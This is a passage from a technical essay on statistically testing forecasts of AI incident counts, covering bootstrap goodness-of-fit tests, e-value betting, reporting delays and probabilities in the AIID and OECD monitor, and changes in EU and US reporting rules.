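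This correction doesn't suit AI incident records very well. The rule that gave six numbers for the earthquakes would give only five for the AIID's 362 incidents for 2025. The theory also assumes a stationary process, one whose average rate and patterns don't change over time, but the AIID's yearly totals keep growing. Baars and colleagues say that allowing for a changing background rate would be difficult, and leave it for later work. Sadeler Perrin, Bonnet and colleagues (2025), in *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline*, know of only one theoretically grounded test for a single long record, which they describe as complex and computationally demanding.

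The correction is unsuitable for a forecast with published parameters because it would erase the error that matters most. A forecast that is too low by a constant amount each day produces a straight line in $X$, which the correction would remove.

*Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* offers a related correction that doesn't need stationarity. The correction suits a large population observed over a fixed period, such as a group of people who may die or the bugs in a program that may cause failures. Its tests on software failures rejected the Jelinski-Moranda model, in which every remaining bug is equally likely to cause the next failure, in favour of the more flexible Littlewood model. The theory requires random variation in the intensity to average out as the population grows. AI incidents may not meet this requirement if a single widely reported case can prompt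 many new entries.

### Simulating the fitting as well

A parametric bootstrap is easier to apply to incident data. It measures the effect of fitting, rather than removing it, by repeating the fit on simulated records. Kling and Vetter (2024), in *On goodness-of-fit testing for self-exciting point processes*, first fit the model and calculate a test statistic from its rescaled intervals. They then simulate many records from the fitted model. For each one, they re-estimate the parameters, rescale the simulated events with the new estimates, and recalculate the statistic. The model fails at the 5% level if the statistic for the real record is larger than 95% of the simulated statistics.

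Every simulated statistic makes the fit look too good for the same reason as the real one does, so the comparison is fair. For a constant rate and twelve incidents, the procedure would give a critical value near 0.30 without a lookup table.

Kling and Vetter tested the bootstrap on 1,000 simulated Poisson records for each of several settings. Its false rejection rate stayed close to 5% even with only 30 expected events, while the uncorrected test almost never rejected. The bootstrap's false rejection rate also stayed reasonably close to 5% for Hawkes processes. When a constant-rate Poisson model was tested on Hawkes data, the bootstrap correctly rejected it more often than the uncorrected test did.

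The choice of test can change the conclusion on real data. Kling and Vetter tested whether volcanic eruptions outside the tropics over most of the last million years fit a constant-rate Poisson process. The uncorrected test gave a p-value of 0.42, but the bootstrap test gave 0.03. A Hawkes model passed the bootstrap test with a p-value of 0.80, which suggests the eruptions came in clusters. Eruptions in the tropics fit a constant rate well.

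The proof that the bootstrap works covers only Poisson processes, including those whose rate varies over time. For Hawkes processes, the evidence comes from simulations, some of them with a changing background rate. Allowing the rate to change matters for AI incidents because almost any plausible model of them has to include growth.

To use the bootstrap on an incident forecast, the analyst has to repeat every step that involved the data on each simulated record. If the real incidents have dates but no times, the analyst has to round the simulated times to whole days. If the forecaster tried several years for a change in the growth rate and kept the one that fitted best, the analyst has to repeat that search too. Keeping the year chosen for the real data would leave out part of the overfitting, so the test would still be too lenient.

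### Fitting on one period and testing on another

If the analyst fits the model on one year and tests it on the next, no incident is used twice, but the usual test can then reject a true model too often. Bonnet, Dion-Blanc and Sadeler Perrin (2025) found this in simulations in *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes*. Testing on the fitting sample had the opposite effect, accepting the true model too often.

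For example, suppose incidents follow a Poisson process with a constant rate and an expected total of $L$ per year, and the forecaster uses the first year's count as the forecast for the second. Each count has a variance of $L$, so the difference between them has a variance of $2L$. The count test accounts only for the variance of the second count, so it rejects the forecast about 17% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. Estimating the rate from five years of data reduces this to about 7%, while estimating it from a single quarter raises it to 38%.

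These extra rejections are mistakes if the aim is to test the model family, since a constant rate did produce the data, but they are correct if the aim is to test an issued forecast, because the forecaster published a Poisson distribution with the wrong mean. The forecast was also too narrow. Someone who has only one year of data to estimate the rate should forecast the next year's total with about twice the variance of a Poisson distribution. The gamma distribution for an uncertain rate, described earlier, adds this extra variance automatically.

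The AIID's totals were 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Used as a Poisson forecast for 2025, the 2024 total was more than eight standard deviations too low. A test of whether the two years could share any constant rate must allow for random variation in both totals, which makes the difference of 129 equal to 5.3 standard deviations. The constant-rate family still fails, but by a smaller margin than the issued forecast.

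Bonnet and colleagues recommend a subsampling method from neuroscience for testing a model family. It requires many independent records of the same process, such as repeated trials with one animal. The analyst estimates the parameters from each record, averages the estimates, and tests the model with those averages on a small random selection of the records. Because the averages use far more data than the test does, the error in the parameters is small compared with the random variation in the test. In their simulations with 500 records, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be for a true model. As with the bootstrap, the theoretical guarantee covers only Poisson processes.

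There is only one record of AI incidents, and its months can't be treated as repeats of the same experiment because the rate keeps rising and an incident in one month can affect the next. For most incident models, the bootstrap is therefore the more practical way to test a family, and later data is the right way to test an issued forecast.

### Tuned intervals and selected models

Forecasters can also overfit by adjusting a forecast until it passes the test meant to check it. The hackathon team's 90% intervals covered all three test years only after tuning. That result is no evidence of calibration, because any method would have covered the three years once its intervals were wide enough.

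The tuned intervals may also be too narrow for future years. Suppose the team widened them just enough to cover the largest of the three past errors, and that next year's error is as likely as any of those three to be the largest of the four, relative to the width of its interval. Next year's total then has a one in four chance of falling outside its interval, so the intervals would cover 75% of new outcomes on average instead of 90%. Reaching 90% this way takes nine past errors. The team may have widened the intervals further, which would make coverage higher.

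Only new outcomes can establish how well the intervals work, and yearly totals provide just one a year. Over 20 future years, a reasonable test would reject the claim of 90% coverage if five or more totals fell outside their intervals. Calibrated intervals would fail this test about 4% of the time. Intervals with a true coverage of 70% would fail it 76% of the time, so even two decades of results might not reveal the poor coverage. Tests on monthly or weekly forecasts would be much quicker.

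Choosing among models has a similar effect. Suppose a test catches a bad model 80% of the time. If a forecaster tries ten bad models on independent data and publishes whichever does best, there is an 89% chance that at least one passes. Models tested on the same record tend to fail together, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be far above the 20% for a single model. Knowing how many models a forecaster tried therefore helps readers judge a claim that the published one passed a goodness-of-fit test.

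### Checking a forecast while it is running

An organisation that relies on an incident forecast will want to find errors early, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst runs a 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data, using all the data so far, the chance of rejecting a correct forecast at least once is about 19%. That chance approaches 100% if the analyst keeps adding batches and testing at the same level.

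Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. A p-value calculated then isn't valid, because the forecaster chose to stop after seeing the data. Waiting the full year can hide the bias, because if it reverses in the second half, the two errors can cancel and leave PIT values that look uniform over the whole year.

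They solve this with e-values. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the forecast is right. You can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with one dollar and betting against the forecast at the odds it implies. If the forecast is right, those odds are fair, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars.

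The gambler can stake the whole amount on each new bet, which multiplies the e-values together. Ville's inequality implies that if the forecast is right, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is still at most 5%, however long the betting continues. The analyst can therefore check the running total every day and reject the forecast as soon as the total reaches 20 dollars. Vovk's approach to forecasters who revise an intensity as they see fit, described earlier, is based on the same idea.

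For a PIT value, the gambler's bet is a probability density on the interval from 0 to 1, and the payout is the height of the density at the observed value. A density that is high near 1, for example, makes money if too many PIT values are large. The gambler may change the density after each outcome, but must choose it before the next one. In simulations, Arnold and colleagues found that such tests had power competitive with that of standard tests that allow only one look at the data.

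If a forecaster issues a three-month total every month, the forecasts overlap, and the results of the last two aren't known when the next one comes out. Multiplying all the e-values together is then invalid. The analyst can instead split the forecasts into three series, each containing every third forecast, multiply the e-values within each series, and average the three products on a date chosen in advance.

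### Betting against an intensity forecast

The same method works directly on intensities. Suppose an analyst suspects that the true rate is $c$ times the forecast rate throughout. The PIT values of the waits would then have the density $c(1-u)^{c-1}$, as shown earlier, so this is the natural bet. Since $1-u = e^{-\tau}$, each completed wait multiplies the gambler's money by

$$c\,e^{-(c-1)\tau}.$$

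The unfinished wait at the end contributes $e^{-(c-1)\tau}$, because the analyst's rate and the forecast rate give different probabilities of seeing no incident for that long. After $N$ incidents, the rescaled intervals and the remainder add up to the compensator $\Lambda$, so the total is

$$E = c^N e^{-(c-1)\Lambda}.$$

The bet is fair for a Poisson forecast. If the forecast is right, $N$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $\Lambda$, and the average of $c^N$ is $e^{(c-1)\Lambda}$, so the average of $E$ is exactly 1.

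For example, suppose an analyst suspects that a forecast is twice as high as it should be and sets $c = 0.5$ before the 100-day record begins. The money then grows between incidents and halves at each one. The table shows the results for the original forecast, with 14 expected incidents, and the doubled forecast, with 28.

| By day | Incidents so far | Expected (original) | E (original) | Expected (doubled) | E (doubled) |
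|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 0.34 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 5 | 4 | 0.23 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 0.31 | 12 | 6.3 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.14 | 20 | 22 |
| 100 | 12 | 14 | 0.27 | 28 | 294 |

The bet against the doubled forecast passes 20 just before day 80, so the analyst could have rejected that forecast almost three weeks before the end of the record. The bet against the original forecast loses money. That doesn't prove the original forecast is right, since a different bet against it might have made money.

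A bet with $c = 0.5$ makes money in the long run only if the true rate is below about 72% of the forecast. At 80%, the forecast is wrong but the gambler still loses. Choosing $c$ after seeing the data would invalidate the guarantee, but the analyst can split the starting money over several values. Putting half on $c = 0.5$ and half on $c = 2$ covers forecasts that are too high or too low. Against the doubled forecast, this pair of bets reaches 20 on day 83 and ends at 147.

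The analyst can also spread the money over all positive values of $c$. If the shares follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the total is

$$E = \frac{N!\,e^{\Lambda}}{(1+\Lambda)^{N+1}}.$$

This gives 68 against the doubled forecast and 0.30 against the original, without any guess about the size or direction of the error.

These bets avoid some difficulties of ordinary tests. The same formula applies to Hawkes forecasts and to forecasters who revise their rate as they learn, provided each intensity uses only past information. It needs no correction for the unfinished interval. Incidents that share a date don't affect the result for a Poisson forecast, because the formula then uses only the number of incidents and the compensator.

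For the same reason, a constant $c$ can't detect clustering or any other problem with the spacing. The analyst would have to bet on a rival forecast with its own intensity $\lambda'$ and compensator $\Lambda'$. The general formula is

$$E = e^{\Lambda - \Lambda'} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lambda'(t_i)}{\lambda(t_i)}.$$

If the rival is a Hawkes forecast, the bet makes money when incidents arrive in the kind of bursts the forecast predicts. The formula can also compare two published forecasts. In the 100-day example, betting on the forecaster who was unsure of the rate, against the one who expected it to double on day 60, turns $1 into $0.48. The reverse bet turns it into about $2.10, and neither amount is close to $20.

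A simple bet can be slow to detect a change partway through the year. Suppose a forecast of 30 incidents a month is right until the end of June, after which the true rate doubles. A gambler who has been betting on $c = 2$ since January will typically have lost almost everything by July, and would need about five more months to recover and reach 20. Dividing the money into twelve equal parts and starting a new bet with one each month works better. The July bet starts with a twelfth of a dollar, but it would typically bring the total to 20 in about two weeks.

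### One total forecast many times

Betting on waits or weekly counts works because each bet concerns a new outcome. Monthly revisions of a forecast for the 2026 total all concern the same outcome, so they need Wilkinson and Ferro's separate test, which relies on ideal forecasts changing only unpredictably. If a forecaster could tell in March that the April forecast would probably be higher, the March forecast should have been higher too.

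The forecast probability of any event, such as a total above 400, is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected future change is zero. Because this holds for the whole distribution at once, Wilkinson and Ferro call the sequence of forecasts a measure-valued martingale.

One consequence is easy to check by hand. Let $p_0$ be the first forecast probability of an event, $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ the revised ones, and let the last value be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In a martingale, the successive changes are uncorrelated, so the expected sum of their squares equals the variance of the final value:

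$$E\left[\sum_k (p_{k+1}-p_k)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the total will exceed 400, then revises this to 70%, 40%, 75%, 35% and 80% before the total passes 400. The squared changes, including the final move to 100%, add up to 0.655, while their expected sum is 0.25. The forecaster appears to be overreacting to news.

Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.6. This ratio is an e-value, since it can't be negative and averages 1 if the forecasts are ideal. A value of 2.6 is well below the 20 needed to reject the forecasts at the 5% level. But if the forecaster showed the same pattern on four questions in a row, each opening after the previous one had closed, the combined e-value would be about 47.

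Forecasters can also react too slowly. If the probability climbs from 50% to 100% in ten equal steps, the squared changes add up to only 0.025, a tenth of the expected sum. One such sequence could occur by chance, but a low average over many questions suggests that the forecaster's revisions are predictable. Correlation between successive changes is another sign of predictability. Counting how often the forecast rises is less reliable, because an ideal forecast can rise a little in most months and occasionally fall a long way.

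## When reporting changes over time

A forecast of recorded incidents can fail because journalists or editors changed their habits, even if AI systems did as much harm as the forecaster expected. It can also pass because a mistake about harm and a mistake about reporting cancel out. A short derivation shows why residuals can't separate harm from reporting.

### Harm, reporting and delay combine into one rate

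Suppose harmful events follow a Poisson process with rate $\lambda(t)$. An event at time $t$ has a probability $p(t)$, called the reporting probability, of ever entering the database. Events that do enter arrive after a random reporting delay with cumulative distribution $G$, so $G(30)$ is the share of eventual entries that arrive within 30 days. Assume that whether and when one event is reported does not depend on what happens to the others.

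An analyst downloads the database on date $s$. In a very short period of length $\Delta$ at time $t$, the chance of a harmful event is $\lambda(t)\Delta$. For the event to appear in the download, someone has to report it at all, and the entry has to take no longer than $s-t$. The events in the download therefore occur at the rate

$$r_s(t) = \lambda(t)\,p(t)\,G(s-t).$$

The download is still a Poisson process, because randomly deleting events from a Poisson process leaves another one. For a count, this takes one line of algebra. If the number of events has a Poisson distribution with mean $L$ and each one stays in the record with probability $q$, the chance that $k$ remain is

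$$\sum_{n \ge k} \frac{e^{-L}L^n}{n!}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k} = \frac{e^{-qL}(qL)^k}{k!},$$

which is a Poisson distribution with mean $qL$.

The rate $r_s(t)$ determines the probability of every possible record. The residuals therefore test only the product of the three factors, whatever the forecast assumes about each of them. For example, all of these histories take the database from 6 to 12 recorded incidents a month, ignoring delays:

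| What changed | Harmful events a month | Reporting probability | Recorded a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reporting | 20, then 20 | 0.3, then 0.6 | 6, then 12 |
| Only harm | 20, then 40 | 0.3, then 0.3 | 6, then 12 |
| Both | 20, then 30 | 0.3, then 0.4 | 6, then 12 |

A larger sample or a better test wouldn't distinguish the three histories, because every record has the same probability under each of them. In general, you can multiply $\lambda(t)$ by any positive function and divide $p(t)$ by the same function without changing the probability of any record, provided $p(t)$ stays between 0 and 1.

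To learn about harm, an analyst has to assume something about reporting. Mengesha and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that stable biases cancel in a comparison of two periods that uses the same method. If the reporting probability didn't change between 2024 and 2025, the 55% rise in the AIID's total means 55% more harm of the kind it records. Harm grew by only about 3% if the reporting probability rose by half, and by 94% if it fell by a fifth. An analyst who can't defend a single assumption can at least report a range like this.

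Erratic reporting causes a different failure. Suppose there are 20 harmful events a month on average, and the reporting probability each month is either 0.3 or 0.6, with equal chance. The recorded count has a mean of 9 and a variance of 18, so a Poisson forecast with mean 9 is too narrow, even though the number of harmful events follows a Poisson distribution. Incidents that trigger one another can also produce this excess variance.

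A forecast on the entry clock avoids the factor $G(s-t)$, since nobody can add an entry to a month that has ended. But its rate mixes together events from many earlier dates:

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda(t-x)\,p(t-x)\,g(x)\,dx,$$

where $g$ is the density of the delay. Entries can then surge because editors worked faster for a month. And if an editor adds thirty old cases in one afternoon, the delays are no longer independent, so the entries aren't a Poisson process even if the events were.

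### Unrecorded events in a Hawkes process

For a Poisson forecast, unrecorded events only lower the rate of recorded events, so the forecaster multiplies the forecast rate by the reporting probability, and the test is exact. A Hawkes forecast is harder to adjust because an unrecorded event still raises the chance of further events, some of which reach the database. For example, criminals might copy a scam from a case that no newspaper covered.

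The toy Hawkes process from earlier has a background rate of 0.5 a day and a branching ratio of 0.4, so it produces 0.83 events a day in the long run. Suppose a database records half of them, at random and without delay, which makes 0.42 a day. A forecaster knows all these numbers but sees only the recorded incidents. The obvious approach is to calculate the Hawkes intensity from the recorded incidents and halve it. On average this gives

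$$0.5 \times (0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.417) = 0.333$$

a day, which is 20% too low. In general the shortfall is $\alpha(1-p)$. Here 40% of events have another event as their direct trigger, and half of those triggers are missing from the database.

The forecaster can correct the average rate by raising the background rate, but the timing will still be wrong. Unrecorded events tend to happen near recorded ones, so the rate just after a recorded incident is higher than the corrected forecast predicts. The ideal forecast averages the full intensity over every pattern of unrecorded events that fits the record, weighted by probability, and then multiplies by $p$. That average has no simple formula but could be approximated by simulation.

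Missing events also hide clustering. Over long periods, the variance of the number of events in this Hawkes process is 2.8 times its mean. If $N$ events occur and $K$ of them reach the database, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = p^2\operatorname{Var}(N) + p(1-p)E[N].$$

The ratio of variance to mean falls to 1.9 if the database records half of the events, and to 1.2 if it records a tenth. A sparse record can therefore pass a test for a Poisson process even when the underlying harms trigger one another quite strongly. If reporting improves, the recorded incidents will look more clustered, although the triggering hasn't changed.

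### How long incidents take to appear

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured reporting delays for two kinds of incident in the AIID. The 75 autonomous vehicle incidents, from July 2014 to February 2025, had a mean delay of 170 days. The 296 deepfake incidents ran from March 2017 to September 2025, and those after 2021 had a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days.

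These figures may overstate the real difference. By September 2025, a deepfake incident from January of that year could have had a recorded delay of at most nine months, while a vehicle incident from 2016 could have had one of many years. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often had delays of several years. Some of the difference is probably real, though, because deepfakes usually spread online, where journalists can find them immediately.

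For vehicles, Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution. It fitted better than an exponential or Weibull distribution. With their parameters, and the delay $x$ in days,

$$G(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln x - 2.84}{2.59}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The median delay is 17 days. About 59% of eventual reports arrive within 30 days and 88% within 365 days, so roughly one in eight takes more than a year.

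The formula doesn't fit the paper's other figures well. It implies a mean delay of about 490 days, or 110 days after removing delays of more than five years, as Abraham and colleagues did with their data. Neither matches the paper's figure of 170 days. They also chose a six-month correction period for vehicles, saying that it covers 95% of delays, but under the formula it covers 82%. And they measured the time from incident to report, while the database entry comes later. The formula is good enough to illustrate slow reporting, but not to score a real forecast.

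### Scoring a correct forecast too early

Suppose a forecaster expects 120 incidents to happen at a steady rate over a year and eventually reach the database. The forecast is correct, and the reporting delays follow the vehicle formula. The table shows how often an analyst who ignores these delays would reject the forecast using the Poisson count test at the 5% level.

| Date of scoring | Share recorded | Average count | Chance of rejection |
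|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of the year | 77% | 93 | 72% |
| Three months later | 85% | 102 | 39% |
| One year later | 91% | 109 | 16% |
| Two years later | 94% | 112 | 10% |

Monthly forecasts suffer more. On 31 December, the database would hold only about 45% of the incidents from December.

Reporting delays also make the rescaled intervals longer as the download date approaches. Thirty days before the download, the recorded rate is 59% of its eventual value, so the intervals average about 1.7 instead of 1. An analyst could easily mistake this for a real slowdown in incidents, perhaps caused by a new safety measure.

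One remedy is to fix the data vintage in advance. The forecaster predicts, say, the number of incidents from 2026 that the AIID will list on 31 March 2027, and the analyst saves a copy of the database that day. In the example above, the right forecast for that vintage is 102 rather than 120. The forecaster must assume editors will keep working at their usual pace until the download date, but later revisions can't change the result.

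Old versions of the data stay in use for a long time, which may explain the hackathon team's lower total for 2024. In March 2026, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) still showed figures retrieved in April 2025.

The OECD's monitor (AIM) is harder to save a fixed copy of, because it offers no bulk download and its website exports at most 100 results at a time. Mengesha and colleagues had to assemble their copy from searches of separate periods. Anyone who plans to score a forecast against AIM should practise making the copy before the deadline.

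The other remedy is to correct for delay. The analyst can either multiply the forecast rate by $G(s-t)$ or divide the recorded counts by the share recorded so far. Dividing the counts distorts the test. Suppose a correct forecast of 100 incidents for December is scored when 45% of them are in the database. The recorded count averages 45, and dividing it by 0.45 gives the correct mean of 100. But the standard deviation of the corrected count is 15, while a Poisson distribution with mean 100 has a standard deviation of 10. A 5% test on corrected counts would therefore reject the correct forecast about 19% of the time.

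Both methods assume that future delays will resemble past ones. If reporting speeds up so that 90% of incidents appear within 30 days instead of 59%, the count at 30 days rises by more than half with no change in harm or in the final total. Abraham and colleagues leave delay distributions that vary over time to future work. For deepfakes, they corrected the last four months of counts, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five.

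Delays estimated from recent incidents tend to be too short, because the slow reports haven't arrived yet. Under the vehicle formula, incidents from 30 days ago that are already visible have a median delay of about 4 days, even though the true median is 17. An analyst who relied on the 4-day figure would conclude that the record was nearly complete.

### Vehicle incidents and mandatory collision reports

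Late reports eventually arrive, but a change in the probability that an incident is reported affects the record permanently and is usually invisible. Autonomous vehicles are a rare case where researchers can check a news-based record against a mandatory one. During the period Abraham and colleagues studied, California required companies testing these vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year.

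The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123. The AIID had between zero and four vehicle incidents a month, while California's Department of Motor Vehicles received up to 22 collision reports. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant, so a simple delay doesn't account for the mismatch.

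Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", by the level and trend of the counts. The phases from the two records matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The AIID had no vehicle incidents in 54% of the months compared, and the method puts every such month in a phase that never occurs in the California data. Agreement therefore could not have exceeded 46%, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.4.

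A correlation of 0.123 is weak evidence that the reporting probability changed, because the correlation would be low even if that probability had stayed constant. The AIID averaged about 0.6 vehicle incidents a month, and California received roughly ten collision reports a month. If each collision had a constant 6% chance of entering the AIID, and collisions followed a Poisson process, the expected correlation would be only about 0.24. The records also cover different events, since the AIID includes other states and cars with driver assistance.

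The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It had been reporting six to eight collisions a month in California, and that number fell to almost none. Over the following six months, vehicle incidents in the AIID rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the AIID showed no sign of the sharp fall in Cruise's collisions. A forecaster who correctly predicted that fall could have failed a test on AIID data.

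### Editors, journalists and monitoring methods

The hackathon team notes that a single person compiled half of the AIID's reports. If that person stopped and nobody took over, new entries might drop by as much as half. According to the earlier power calculation, a count test can detect a drop of half with about 23 expected incidents. At the 2025 pace, a forecast of new entries that had been accurate for years could fail the test within about three weeks.

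Media attention can reinforce itself, because a summary of past incidents can prompt journalists to look for new ones, which then enter the database. In early 2026, an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that the Guardian ran a story four days later about fraud "on an industrial scale", and called the blog post a study.

An automated monitor's detection rate can change overnight. Suppose the OECD switched to a language model that recognises 75% of the incidents in its news feed instead of 60%. AIM's count would rise by 25%. At the recent average of 326 incidents a month, a count test would probably detect the jump within two weeks, assuming Poisson variation and no duplicates. If the OECD also ran the new model on old articles, counts for past months would rise too, and the jump would disappear from the current database. A forecast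 made before the switch would then look too low for every month, including months for which it had already passed the test.

When the date of a reporting change is known, the analyst can test the periods before and after it separately. The date has to come from an announcement or a change log. If the analyst picks it by looking for a jump in the residuals, the test needs the same correction as any other choice made after seeing the data.

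### Reporting duties in December 2026

New laws could also change reporting, but so far they have had less effect than their publicity suggests. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* notice on the draft guidance gave August 2026 as the start date.

The EU then postponed much of the high-risk regime. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A summary from the European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

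The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, which sets out the reporting duty, is in a different chapter, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions outside the postponement began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so the reporting duty seems to have few or no systems to apply to until December 2027. A forecaster who expected a sharp rise in EU reports in late 2026 was probably too early.

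The amendment also changes who receives some reports. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), providers of high-risk systems that the EU's AI Office supervises will report to that office instead of a national authority. The postponed sections do not include a separate duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive, so even a large increase in reports might never appear in a public database.

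California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers only a handful of developers, who must report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The law doesn't require public disclosure. New York's similar law starts in 2027. Neither law is likely to add many entries to the AIID.

The US rules for reporting vehicle crashes have a more direct effect because they determine what the regulator counts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. An amended order took effect on 16 June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and only one company needs to report each crash unless another has different information. Minor crashes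 of automated vehicles no longer count if the expected damage is $1,000 or less, unless the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved.

Under the order, companies also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, if the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag opened.

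The number of crash reports should therefore fall even if the roads are no safer. If the new rules removed a fifth of the reports, a forecast based on the old rules would have an 80% chance of failing the count test after about 176 expected reports. The analyst can avoid this by applying the new criteria to the old crashes, but only if the old reports contain the necessary details, such as the cost of the damage.

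### Measuring exposure and reporting

Separating harm from reporting requires information from outside the incident record. A common first step is to measure exposure, meaning how much people use the AI systems. The rate of harmful events is then exposure multiplied by harmful events per use, and a forecaster can predict harmful events per use without predicting how quickly the technology will spread. This assumes that the exposure figures cover the same systems as the incidents, and it leaves the reporting probability unknown.

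For vehicles, exposure is the distance driven. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 AIID incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. That gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate per mile seemed to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is also hard to interpret because the incidents came from several states, while the mileage covers only California.

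Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They counted the stars that users gave each program and halved the weight of a star every 24 months. From February to September 2025, deepfake incidents averaged 13.2 a month, the highest level in the data. Relative to the GitHub index and media attention, though, they were close to their historical average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really fell or the index grew faster than the incidents. Giving a star takes little effort and is weak evidence that anyone used the program, so the second explanation is at least as plausible.

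Mengesha and colleagues estimated both harm and exposure for American conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in an estimated 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of these harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, while their share of all conversations about suicide or self-harm fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, which is a large assumption.

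The AIID had two individual cases of this kind for 2024 and six for 2025, so recorded cases tripled while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 70%. Taken at face value, the chance that a harmful conversation led to a recorded case nearly doubled. The counts are far too small to be sure, and the recorded cases are much more serious than a typical bad answer. But you would expect this pattern after a year of lawsuits and news stories about chatbots and suicide.

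Another approach is to model the reporting probability, usually with some measure of media attention. Abraham and colleagues included Google searches for "deepfake" in a regression of monthly incidents. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the expected number of incidents was 88% higher, after allowing for exposure and a time trend. The p-value was 0.121, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

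The analyst has to assume that searches reflect attention and not harm. A real wave of deepfake fraud would also make people search for the word "deepfake", and the regression would then wrongly attribute some of that harm to better reporting. A forecast for 10 March also can't use the search total for the whole of March, which isn't known yet, so it has to use earlier searches or include a forecast of the searches themselves.

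We can estimate the reporting probability directly by using a second source, if the two sources collect incidents independently. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 80, and 40 are in both. The first database contains 40 of the second one's 80 incidents, so its reporting probability is about 0.5, and the true total is about 60/0.5 = 120. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

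The AIID and AIM are a poor pair for this method because both depend on the news. If half of all harmful events never make the news, both databases miss them, and the true total in the example is 240. A rise in media interest would also increase both counts, so a rise in both is weak evidence that harm increased. Mandatory reports, insurance claims or hospital records would make a better second source, provided the analyst can tell which entries describe the same event.

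A second source is useful if it misses few incidents, because better reporting alone can then raise its count only slightly. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed. At that rate, better reporting alone could raise the count by no more than 10%. If the AIID picks up about 6% of vehicle collisions, better reporting could raise its count more than sixteenfold.

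## When incidents depend on one another

Time-rescaling works even when incidents depend on one another, as long as the forecast's intensity responds correctly to past incidents. The rescaled intervals are then independent.

Suppose one forecaster forecasts incidents with a Hawkes process that has a background rate of 0.1 incidents a day, a branching ratio of 0.5 and a decay rate of 2 per day, which gives a long-run average of 0.2 incidents a day. Another forecaster publishes a constant rate of 0.2 a day. The database then records 12 incidents in 60 days, and both compensators end at 12.

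| Incident on day | Wait (days) | Rescaled, Hawkes | u, Hawkes | Rescaled, constant | u, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.80 | 0.83 |
| 21.0 | 12.0 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 21.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 21.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 26.0 | 4.3 | 1.24 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 41.0 | 15.0 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 41.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
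| 41.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 41.7 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 42.3 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 52.0 | 9.7 | 1.80 | 0.84 | 1.94 | 0.86 |
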